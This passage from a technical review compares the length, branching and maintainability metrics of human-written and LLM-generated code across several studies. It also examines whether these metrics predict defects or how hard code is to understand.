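Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-OSS wrote longer functions than people did, but in the Naples data gpt-oss-20B's C functions are 55% as long as human ones. The programming language and the 512-token limit on the model's answers may each explain part of this difference.

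In the Naples group's calibration test, gpt-oss-20B repeated 2,000 of ChatGPT's tasks. Half of these tasks are in Python, so the test could help resolve the conflict. Improta and colleagues found that the newer model wrote longer functions than ChatGPT in both Python and Java. Its Python code also triggered more Pylint warnings, while the total number of warnings for Java was about the same.

The article does not give average lengths for this test. Every task also has a human-written function, so researchers could use the group's data package to check whether gpt-oss-20B's Python functions were at least as long as the human ones.

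Improta and colleagues conclude that replacing ChatGPT with gpt-oss-20B does not change how the models rank, and that the OpenAI model's code is closest to human code in both cases. Their main results contradict this for Python, where Qwen's functions are closer than ChatGPT's to the human averages for both length and cyclomatic complexity. The calibration still shows that two models from one company can differ enough to affect the measured gap between human and generated code.

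### Claude Opus 4.8 on CQBench

Claude Opus 4.8 is the newest model in these comparisons. The 600 tasks on which Improta and colleagues tested it come from CQBench, a benchmark that they built from the Naples data to see whether new models repeat the problems of older ones. They chose the tasks in three steps:

1. At least two of the three older models had to have written a substantial answer, with a line count or Halstead volume of at least 10% of the human function's.
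2. Each of those models had to have triggered at least three warnings about defects or security.
3. The same models had to have at least one type of defect or vulnerability in common.

The human function also had to parse, match the requested signature and contain nontrivial code. 27,346 tasks qualified, about 4% of those with complete measurements. The group then sampled 200 tasks per language, keeping the benchmark's mix of defect and security problems.

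| Share of the human average | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, lines | 98.7% | 94.9% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Halstead volume | 86.3% | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| Three older models, lines, all Naples tasks | 51% | 55% | 43% |

The last row covers different tasks, so the table does not show how much of the increase comes from the newer model. The selection also favours tasks on which models write long answers. Suppose a model writes 5 lines for half of its tasks and 15 lines for the other half, and triggers an average of one warning per five lines. If the warnings occur at random, a 5-line answer has an 8% chance of triggering three or more, and a 15-line answer has a 58% chance. Selecting only answers with three or more warnings would give an average length of 13.8 lines, compared with 10 for all answers.

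If two older models wrote long answers to a task, Claude will probably write a long one too, perhaps because the task's docstring is unusually detailed. Improta and colleagues warn against applying rates from CQBench to the original tasks. The benchmark includes the older models' answers, so they could measure the effect of selection by publishing those models' average lengths on the same 600 tasks. If the older models also came close to the human length on these tasks, Claude's figures would be weak evidence of progress.

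The sample is also small for a metric that varies so much. If human lengths vary as much on these tasks as in the full Python data, the average for 200 human functions has a margin of error of about 17%. Comparing Claude with people on the same tasks should reduce the ratio's margin of error, but the difference between 98.7% in Python and 94.9% in Java is probably too small to interpret.

Functions of similar length can do different things. In Python, Claude wrote almost as many lines as people did, but its Halstead volume was 14% lower, so its lines contained less on average. The analysers reported similar numbers of defects for Claude and the human developers, 933 and 947, but found possible vulnerabilities in 30.2% of Claude's answers and 22.7% of the human functions.

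### Programs that pass tests tend to be longer

The October 2026 profile of 73 models by Huang and colleagues found that models that solved more LiveCodeBench problems generally wrote more lines of code, with higher average complexity. Programs that passed the tests were also longer, on average, than those that failed. These results offer some support for the idea that better models write longer functions because their code is more complete. The study included no human-written programs, so it cannot show whether the best models' code matches or exceeds human code in length and complexity.

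The tendency of better models to write more code was weaker when the researchers repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval. Many HumanEval problems need only a few lines, which may leave little room for longer solutions.

Models of similar ability can write very different amounts of code. On hard problems, the best model from each company averaged between 25.7 source lines (Mistral Large) and 49.7 (OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B). Claude Opus 4 averaged 30.2 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 47.8. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not directly cover models from late 2026.

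The complexity scores depend on a choice that is easy to miss. The paper reports averages for all programs and for the programs that passed the tests. On easy problems, these two groups should be almost the same, because the models solve nearly all of them:

| Model, easy problems | Functions per program | Source lines, all (passing) | Complexity, all (passing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.35 | 12.80 (12.79) | 6.50 (6.10) |
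| Claude Opus 4 | 0.86 | 9.93 (9.91) | 8.16 (3.54) |

The average length of Claude's programs barely changes, but their average complexity falls by more than half. A few failed programs are unlikely to cause such a large drop. Radon calculates complexity for functions and classes, and some of Claude's programs contain neither. The researchers may have left those programs out of one average and counted them as zero in the other. Complexity drops similarly for Kimi-k1.6, Grok-3-Mini and Qwen3, whose easy programs also average fewer than one function each.

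Claude's code is more complex than DeepSeek's in the first average but much less complex in the second. Any comparison that uses Radon on scripts needs a rule for handling code outside functions, particularly if people and models differ in how often they use functions.

### Programming exercises

Licorish, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human and LLM Generated Code*, compared code by GPT-4 and a human programmer on 72 Python tasks, including solving a Sudoku and simulating a pandemic. GPT-4's code was more complex, with an average Radon complexity score of 5.0, compared with 3.1 for the human code. They used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2024.

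One person wrote all the human code in the comparison, a fourth-year computing student with some software development experience. Another programmer might have written quite different code. The prompts may also have encouraged GPT-4 to add branches. For example, the original description of one task is to write a function that approximates the sine function, but the GPT-4 prompt also includes a request for error handling of invalid inputs.

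GPT-4's code passed 87.3% of the tests and the student's passed 54.9%, so the student's code may be simpler partly because it is incomplete. Improta and colleagues explain the models' short functions in their own data the same way.

GPT-4's reported complexity scores range only from 4.5 to 5.4 across all 72 tasks, which is a reason for caution because the tasks include both a Sudoku solver and a simple web request. Averaging over the functions in each file would reduce the variation, but it seems unlikely to bring such different programs within one point of each other.

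Xu and colleagues, in *code_transformed*, found that all of their models wrote more complex Python than people did for problems from the competition site Codeforces. In C and C++, every model except Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote less complex code than people. The choice of model cannot explain this reversal. One possible explanation is that competitors often paste ready-made routines into their C++ solutions, which adds branches, while their Python solutions are more often short scripts.

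CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, fits the pattern for older models. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), researchers adapted it by prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of extra inputs and leaves the model itself unchanged. Human code was longer than CodeLlama's and had a higher average cyclomatic complexity, at 4.50 compared with 3.79. After subtracting the 1 that every function starts with, human code had 1.25 times as many decisions. The ratio in the Naples Python data is about 2.

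CodeLlama's code still had a higher Halstead volume, which the paper presents as a sign of greater lexical diversity. That conclusion is doubtful because Radon calculates volume from a narrow set of operators, mainly arithmetic, comparison and logical ones. Version B of `parse_port` has a volume of zero under Radon's rule but about 72 under the Naples group's definition, so the two studies' volumes are not comparable.

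Improta and colleagues cite work by Dou and colleagues in which generated solutions were sometimes shorter than the reference solutions but more complex. They also cite a study of SQL in which models, under some prompts, wrote more complex queries than people did.

*Can LLMs Generate Higher Quality Code Than Humans?* is less useful for this question because its main result concerns overall quality. Jamil, Abid and Shamail (2025) gave all 164 HumanEval problems to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with three kinds of prompt, producing 984 samples. They measured these samples and the benchmark's human solutions with Radon, Pylint, Bandit and Complexipy, then combined the metrics into one ranking by distance from an ideal set of scores. GPT-4 with the most detailed prompts came first, ahead of the human solutions. The combined ranking does not show whether GPT-4's code was shorter or longer than the human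 code, and incomplete code might rank higher because its complexity score is low.

Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, used the analyser SonarQube to compare LLM-generated and human-written Python solutions to introductory, interview and competition problems. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026), which appears to summarize the same study, says the model was GPT-4o and the problems came from the APPS benchmark. The model's code had fewer bugs overall, but on competition problems it sometimes had structural issues that the human code did not. Bug counts alone don't show whether the model or the humans wrote more lines or branches.

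### Code in real repositories

All the studies above measured models' answers before any developer had edited them. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at code that developers had chosen to keep and found only small differences between human and AI code in length, tokens and branching.

They inferred who wrote the code from comments in it, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They searched GitHub for 66 phrases, each pairing one of six words, such as "by" or "using", with one of eleven AI tool names. Many matches did not indicate AI-written code, such as a program that calls ChatGPT to translate text. They removed these with a set of rules, a language model and some manual labelling, which left 19,816 files.

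A comment may refer to one function or a whole file. The team linked each comment to the smallest piece of code it seemed to describe, usually the function that contained it or came just after it. In a manual check of 100 functions, they judged that the comment described the function as AI-generated in 87 cases. For whole files, the figure was 98 out of 100.

They then matched each piece of AI code with up to two pieces of human code from the same repository, in the same language and from nearby folders. The human code had to come from a stable period before the first visible use of AI in that repository. Where possible, its length was within 20% of the AI code's length. For code of up to five lines, the match could be up to twice as long.

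Matching by length removes most of any length gap before the comparison begins. If models wrote functions half as long as people's, the team would match each short AI function with a short human one and find almost no difference in length. Matching also removes much of any difference in branching, which tends to rise with length. Mao and colleagues contrast their results with the larger gaps in earlier studies, but their results suggest only that AI and human code of similar length in the same project has similar structure. This could be true even if AI functions are usually much shorter. To test for a length gap, the team would need to compare the AI functions with all the earlier human functions in each repository.

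Mao and colleagues measure effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the Naples Python data, d between people and ChatGPT is about 0.5 for the number of lines and 0.4 for CC. The average human function has nearly twice as many lines as ChatGPT's, but the effect is only medium because function lengths vary so much.

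**Mislabelled code.** Wrong labels would make any real difference look smaller. If mislabelled code otherwise resembles the rest, the relationship is:

observed gap = (a − c) × true gap

Here a is the share of "AI" code that AI really wrote, and c is the share of "human" code that AI really wrote. The manual check suggests that a is about 0.87. We don't know c, because developers don't always mention AI in a comment. If c is 0.05, a true gap of 6.2 lines, as in the Naples Python data, would appear as about 5.1 lines, so mislabelling on this scale would hide only a small part of a large gap.

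Human edits could have a larger effect. A developer who asks ChatGPT for `parse_port` and gets version B might add the range check before committing the code but leave the comment that credits ChatGPT. If developers restored half of the missing lines on average, the gap would halve again, to about 2.5 lines. Developers may also discard incomplete answers or ask the model to revise them. Mao and colleagues suggest review and revision as a reason for the small differences. This is plausible, but they could not see how much of each function a person had changed.

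In the repositories, 27.57% of lines in the human files were duplicated, compared with 14.29% in the AI files, mostly because of code that appeared in more than one file. The human sample was larger, so it had more chances for duplicates, but the difference remained when the team kept one human match per AI sample. This result contradicts the idea that AI code is more repetitive, but the measure captures copied blocks of code, so it does not rule out the more repetitive structure that the Naples group found with n-gram models.

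Improta and colleagues consider their own paired design cleaner, because Mao and colleagues had to infer authorship and compared human and AI functions that do different jobs. If developers use AI mainly for simple helper functions, for example, a difference between the human and AI code could come from the task.

These advantages matter for measuring what models write on their own. But Improta and colleagues compare finished human code, which developers may have revised for years, with a model's first answer to a short description. The repository code is closer to what a maintainer has to read. Improta and colleagues describe the other study as limited to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, although it also reports security results for C, C++, Java and other languages.

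### Which author writes more

| Result | Study | Models | Human code | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write more | Improta and colleagues, main data | ChatGPT, gpt-oss-20B, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder | Functions from public projects | Human functions about twice as long |
| People write more | Rahman and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku | Standalone Python functions | AI functions shorter and simpler |
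| People write more | *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* | CodeLlama-7B | Human-written Python | CC 4.50 for people, 3.79 for the model |
| People write more | Xu and colleagues, C and C++ | Six models | Competition solutions | Lower CC for all models but one |
| Little difference | Improta and colleagues, CQBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 600 selected functions | 95% to 99% of human length in Python and Java, 79% in C |
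| Little difference | Mao and colleagues | Mostly ChatGPT | Code of similar length in the same repository | Small effect sizes |
| Models write more | Rahman and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS | Standalone Python functions | AI functions longer and more complex |
| Models write more | Licorish and colleagues | GPT-4 | One student, 72 tasks | CC 5.0 for the model, 3.1 for the student |
| Models write more | Xu and colleagues, Python | Six models | Competition solutions | Higher CC for all models |

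For cyclomatic complexity (CC), "write more" in the table means writing more branches, because the GPT-4 comparison and the competition results don't show whether humans or LLMs wrote more lines.

Model age probably explains the split within Rahman and colleagues' results, because all four models had the same tasks, prompts and human functions for comparison. Model age cannot explain why GPT-4 wrote more complex code than the student, because GPT-4 is older than Qwen2.5-Coder, which wrote much simpler code than people did in the Naples data. The request for error handling and the use of only one student are more likely reasons.

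The human baseline varies a lot between studies. Average CC for human Python code is 3.1 in the student's programs, 4.02 in the Naples data and 4.50 in the CodeLlama comparison. Model-generated code with an average of 3.8 would look more complex than human code in the first study and simpler in the other two. Some of this variation comes from the tasks and some from the tools, since the Naples group used lizard and the other two studies used Radon.

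Researchers could separate these explanations by asking an older model, a newer model and several professional developers to write the same functions, once from a plain description and once with a request for error handling.

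## Whether the metrics indicate quality

Because the Naples models' functions have about half the lines and decisions of human ones, it is tempting to conclude that they are better code. The argument has two premises:

1. AI-generated functions score lower than human functions on size and branching.
2. Functions with lower scores are easier to maintain and contain fewer faults.

The first premise is true of the models in the Naples data but not of some newer ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The second is doubtful for any model, since a function can be short because it is well written or because it is missing a check.

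In the Naples data, shorter functions do not always have fewer reported problems. Improta and colleagues ran static analysers, which look for likely mistakes without running the code, on every function. DeepSeek's C functions average 7 lines and 0.99 warnings each, while the human ones average 26 lines and 0.80 warnings. In Java, Semgrep, an analyser for security problems, reported possible vulnerabilities in 3.0% of the human functions and, depending on the model, 6.1% to 19.6% of the generated ones, although the generated functions are shorter. In C, however, the human functions have the most high-severity security findings, 13,565 against 5,941 to 11,491 for the models, largely because of possible buffer overflows.

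### Defects at equal length

For each author, the group also tested whether functions with higher scores have more defects. It counted each warning from Pylint (Python), PMD (Java) or Clang-Tidy (C) as a defect, after excluding rules about style, documentation and security.

Longer functions tended to have more defects for every author in every language. The group measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two quantities rank the functions and runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. For human Java code, the correlation between lines of code and defects was +0.55.

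CC also correlated with defects, at about +0.49 for human Java code. But functions with many branches are usually long, and a long function gives an analyser more code to object to. A partial rank correlation removes the effect of length. It uses each function's rank by length to predict its rank by CC and its rank by defects. Some functions will have more branches than their length predicts, and some will have more defects than it predicts. The partial correlation measures how far these are the same functions:

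r(CC, D given L) = (r(CC, D) − r(CC, L) × r(D, L)) / √((1 − r(CC, L)²) × (1 − r(D, L)²))

D is the number of defects and L is the number of lines. The published results for human Java code imply a correlation of about 0.76 between CC and length, which gives:

(0.49 − 0.76 × 0.55) / √((1 − 0.76²) × (1 − 0.55²)) = 0.072 / 0.543 ≈ 0.13

The other metrics also lost most of their correlation with defects:

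| Metric (human Java code) | Correlation with defects | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | +0.49 | +0.13 |
| Nesting depth | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Halstead volume | +0.49 | +0.05 |
| Maintainability index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.13 means CC predicts less than 2% of the remaining variation in the defect ranks. Improta and colleagues found similar drops for ChatGPT's Java code and for human Python and C. For vulnerabilities, no metric had an adjusted correlation above 0.21 in absolute value for any author or language.

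In these results, once we know how long a function is, its CC helps little in predicting how many warnings it will get. This doesn't show that branches are harmless, because CC and length overlap so much that the adjustment attributes most of their shared association with warnings to length.

In some of DeepSeek's code, simpler functions had more warnings about how functions and classes are organized. After the adjustment, the correlation between Halstead volume and these warnings was −0.45 in Python and −0.42 in Java. Improta and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's tendency to generate simple classes and other structures that the code never uses, which have few branches but produce many warnings.

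### What the analysers count as a defect

A warning does not always indicate a fault. In the human-written Python code, 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings are for using a part of an object whose name starts with an underscore, which by convention marks it as internal. Developers often do this on purpose.

In the running example, Pylint's warnings would make Version A look worse than Version B, even though Version A is the one with the checks. Version A would get a warning because it catches a `ValueError` and raises a `ConfigError` without recording the original error. Version B would avoid that warning because it has no error handling, and Pylint has no rule to detect that 70000 is not a valid port.

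PMD's rules against high cyclomatic and cognitive complexity produced 28,500 of the 202,129 warnings about human Java code, or 14%. Even the remaining correlation of +0.13 therefore arises partly because high complexity itself counts as a warning.

The same problem affects the number of parameters in C. Its adjusted correlation with "interface" defects is +0.56 for human code, one of the strongest in the study. But 96% of those defects come from a single Clang-Tidy rule, which warns when two neighbouring parameters have similar types and a caller could easily swap them. A function with one parameter can never trigger this rule, and each extra parameter adds another neighbouring pair that could. Standard C functions such as `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory, also have such parameters. Improta and colleagues therefore do not treat the correlation as evidence that functions with more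 parameters are worse.

A better test would use faults that developers later had to fix. The Naples data do not include such faults, and the models' functions were never part of a working program in which a fault could appear.

### The maintainability index

The maintainability index combines length, branching and Halstead volume into one score. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister proposed it in the early 1990s, and Microsoft later rescaled it to run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meant to indicate code that is easier to maintain. Improta and colleagues used Microsoft's version:

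MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln NLOC) / 171)

V is Halstead volume and ln is the natural logarithm. All three counts lower the score, so removing code nearly always raises it:

| Function | NLOC | CC | Volume | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 5 | 272 | 60.5 |
| Version A without the range check | 8 | 4 | 181 | 64.0 |
| Version B | 2 | 2 | 72 | 80.1 |
| Version B, signature over three lines | 4 | 2 | 72 | 73.6 |

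Deleting the range check from version A raises its score by 3.5 points. Version B, which lacks both checks, scores almost 20 points more than version A.

The maintainability index depends mostly on length. Halving the number of lines adds 6.6 points, even if only the layout changes, as the two forms of version B show. Halving the Halstead volume adds 2.1 points, and removing one decision adds only 0.13 directly.

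Every model has a higher average index than people in all three languages. The table shows the total number of defects in brackets.

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60.56 (429,247) | 59.78 (202,129) | 52.08 (224,585) |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT; gpt-oss-20B for C) | 67.96 (185,110) | 64.53 (161,056) | 57.67 (190,828) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 69.85 (319,643) | 65.98 (242,437) | 68.15 (277,955) |
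| Qwen2.5-Coder | 67.57 (574,916) | 69.47 (123,180) | 60.89 (239,334) |
| Models' average lead over people, in points | 7.90 | 6.88 | 10.15 |

Improta and colleagues decline to call this lead a finding. The index is calculated from size, branching and volume, so an author who writes shorter functions gets a higher score whatever the quality of the code. The published averages support this explanation, since putting the human and model averages for the three counts into the formula predicts leads of about 9.0, 8.0 and 11.2 points. The actual leads are slightly smaller, probably because the formula's logarithms give less weight to the very long human functions that raise the averages.

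The code with the highest index doesn't always have the fewest defects, either. In Java, Qwen's code has the highest index and the fewest defects, but in C, DeepSeek's code has the highest index and the most defects.

It is also unclear whether a lead of 7 to 10 points would matter to a maintainer. Microsoft's Visual Studio rates any score of 20 or more as good, and all the averages in the table are far above that.

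### How hard the code is to understand

Maintainers have to understand code before they can change it safely. If code with lower scores were easier to understand, that would be a reason to prefer shorter functions even if the scores were unrelated to defects.

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, combined data from ten experiments in which about 930 students and professional developers read 427 pieces of code. Depending on the experiment, participants worked out what the code would print, answered questions about it, looked for a bug or rated how clear it was. The researchers correlated these results with each piece's cognitive complexity, a metric that gives nested branches extra weight.

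| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | +0.54 | −0.03 to +0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to +0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of clarity | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | +0.40 | −0.10 to +0.68 |
| Brain deactivation, a sign of concentration | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to +0.20 |

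People took longer over code with higher cognitive complexity and found it less clear, but they made only slightly more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers made up for the difficulty by taking more time.

This is the best evidence in favour of a structural metric, but the analysis did not control for length, and longer code takes longer to read even if it is simple. The analysis also averaged the results for each piece of code across all its readers. This removes the differences between readers, so the correlations overstate how well the metric would predict one person's reading time.

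Other experiments found weaker relationships. In one of the ten, Scalabrino and colleagues had 63 professional developers read 50 Java methods and tested 121 metrics, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity. Only one metric correlated with reading time, at 0.11, and the strongest correlation with the developers' ratings was −0.13. A later analysis of the same data found that combinations of metrics correlated weakly but significantly with understanding.

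The type of task may matter too. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study of answers to a first-year Java exam, in which CC and nesting depth correlated with how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but not with how well they explained in plain English what the code did. More branches make code harder to trace, but maintainers also need to understand what it is for, and the branch count may be a poor measure of how hard that is.

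### Measuring readers' mental effort

In *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, Hao, Hijazi and colleagues (2023) measured effort more directly. They used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain activity of 27 programmers as they read three Java programs, for up to ten minutes per program. An eye tracker recorded which part of the code each programmer was looking at, so the researchers could calculate cognitive load separately for each function.

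CC ranks two of the functions in the wrong order. The first counts the numbers in a list that lie between two limits. It has 10 lines, a CC of 5 and an average load of 14.35. The second turns a string of digits into a list of numbers in reverse order. It has 12 lines and a lower CC of 4, but an average load of 25.54. Its load per line is also about 50% higher, so length does not explain the difference. Hao and colleagues point to its more complicated data, its calls to library functions and its less obvious algorithm, none of which affect CC. Cognitive complexity also ranks the two functions wrongly, but Halstead volume, which reflects the amount of data, ranks them correctly.

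Overall, length tracked cognitive load better than CC did. Ranking the six functions in the three programs by lines of code gives the same order as ranking them by cognitive load. With only six functions, this is weak evidence, and the load adds up over reading time, which favours any measure of length.

The programmers' ratings suggest that perceived effort levels off as CC rises. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the mental effort at 4.87 for the program with the highest CC, a single function with a CC of 22, and at 4.70 for a program whose most complex function has a CC of 7. Some people gave up on the function with a CC of 22 before their time ran out, and its average reading time was shorter (457 seconds, compared with 504). Reading time can therefore understate the difficulty of very hard code, which is a problem for experiments that rely on it.

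Brain-scan studies give mixed evidence. Peitek and colleagues (2021), in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, scanned 19 people as they read short pieces of code and compared the results with more than 41 metrics. The metrics only partly explained the readers' mental effort. Longer code demanded more attention, and code with a larger vocabulary put more strain on working memory. By contrast, *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) found that the type of control flow made no difference to brain responses in scans of 24 people reading Python and 19 reading a visual programming language.

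No metric based only on the code can account for the reader. *GazePrinter* (2026) points out that a function's CC and cognitive complexity stay the same no matter how often a programmer has read it. Version A has a CC of 5 for every reader, but a developer who wrote it last week will find it easier to understand than a new colleague will.

None of these experiments compared human-written functions with AI-generated ones for the same task. Even if shorter code is easier to read, a maintainer may still need to work out which inputs version B fails to check.

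### What the metrics are useful for

The metrics have some uses even if low scores do not indicate good code. They take little effort to compute and are repeatable. Improta and colleagues could measure almost 800,000 human functions and three generated versions of each, while the ten comprehension experiments together covered only 427 pieces of code.

A team that cannot review everything can start with the functions that have unusually high metric values. PMD gave 15,435 warnings for high cyclomatic complexity (CC) in the human Java code, which is at most 7% of the functions. But a threshold will miss some difficult code. In the EEG experiment, a CC limit of 10 would have flagged the function with a CC of 22, which had an average comprehension score of 2.73 out of 6. It would have missed the program whose highest CC was 7, although its average score was lower, at 2.60.

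Developers seem willing to act on warnings about complex code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues cite an early evaluation of cognitive complexity in 22 open-source projects, which reported a 77% acceptance rate for the metric, based on whether developers fixed the code it flagged. This shows that developers found the warnings reasonable, but not that their changes made the code easier to understand.

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is useful for planning tests because it gives an upper limit on the number needed to run every branch of a function, provided that some input can reach each branch. If a model writes a function with a CC of 12 and supplies three tests, a reviewer can tell from those numbers alone that the tests don't cover all 12 of McCabe's independent paths. This works equally well for human and AI code, although a low CC may mean that checks are missing.

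A very low score can be a sign that code is missing. CQBench applies its 10% minimum for line count or Halstead volume to new models' answers too. Without this rule, a model could return almost no code and still get a "clean" result, because an analyser would find no defects in it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave clean answers to 27.5% of the Python tasks, compared with 31.5% for the human functions.

The limit is low enough that some unfinished functions meet it. If a model answered the request for `parse_port` with only the signature and `pass`, its answer would have 20% of version A's lines (two of ten) and 14% of version A's volume, which meets the requirement. A two-line stub falls below the limit only if the human function has more than 20 lines and a correspondingly large volume, and the average human Python function has about 13 lines. Pylint would probably still flag the stub because neither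 of its parameters is used.
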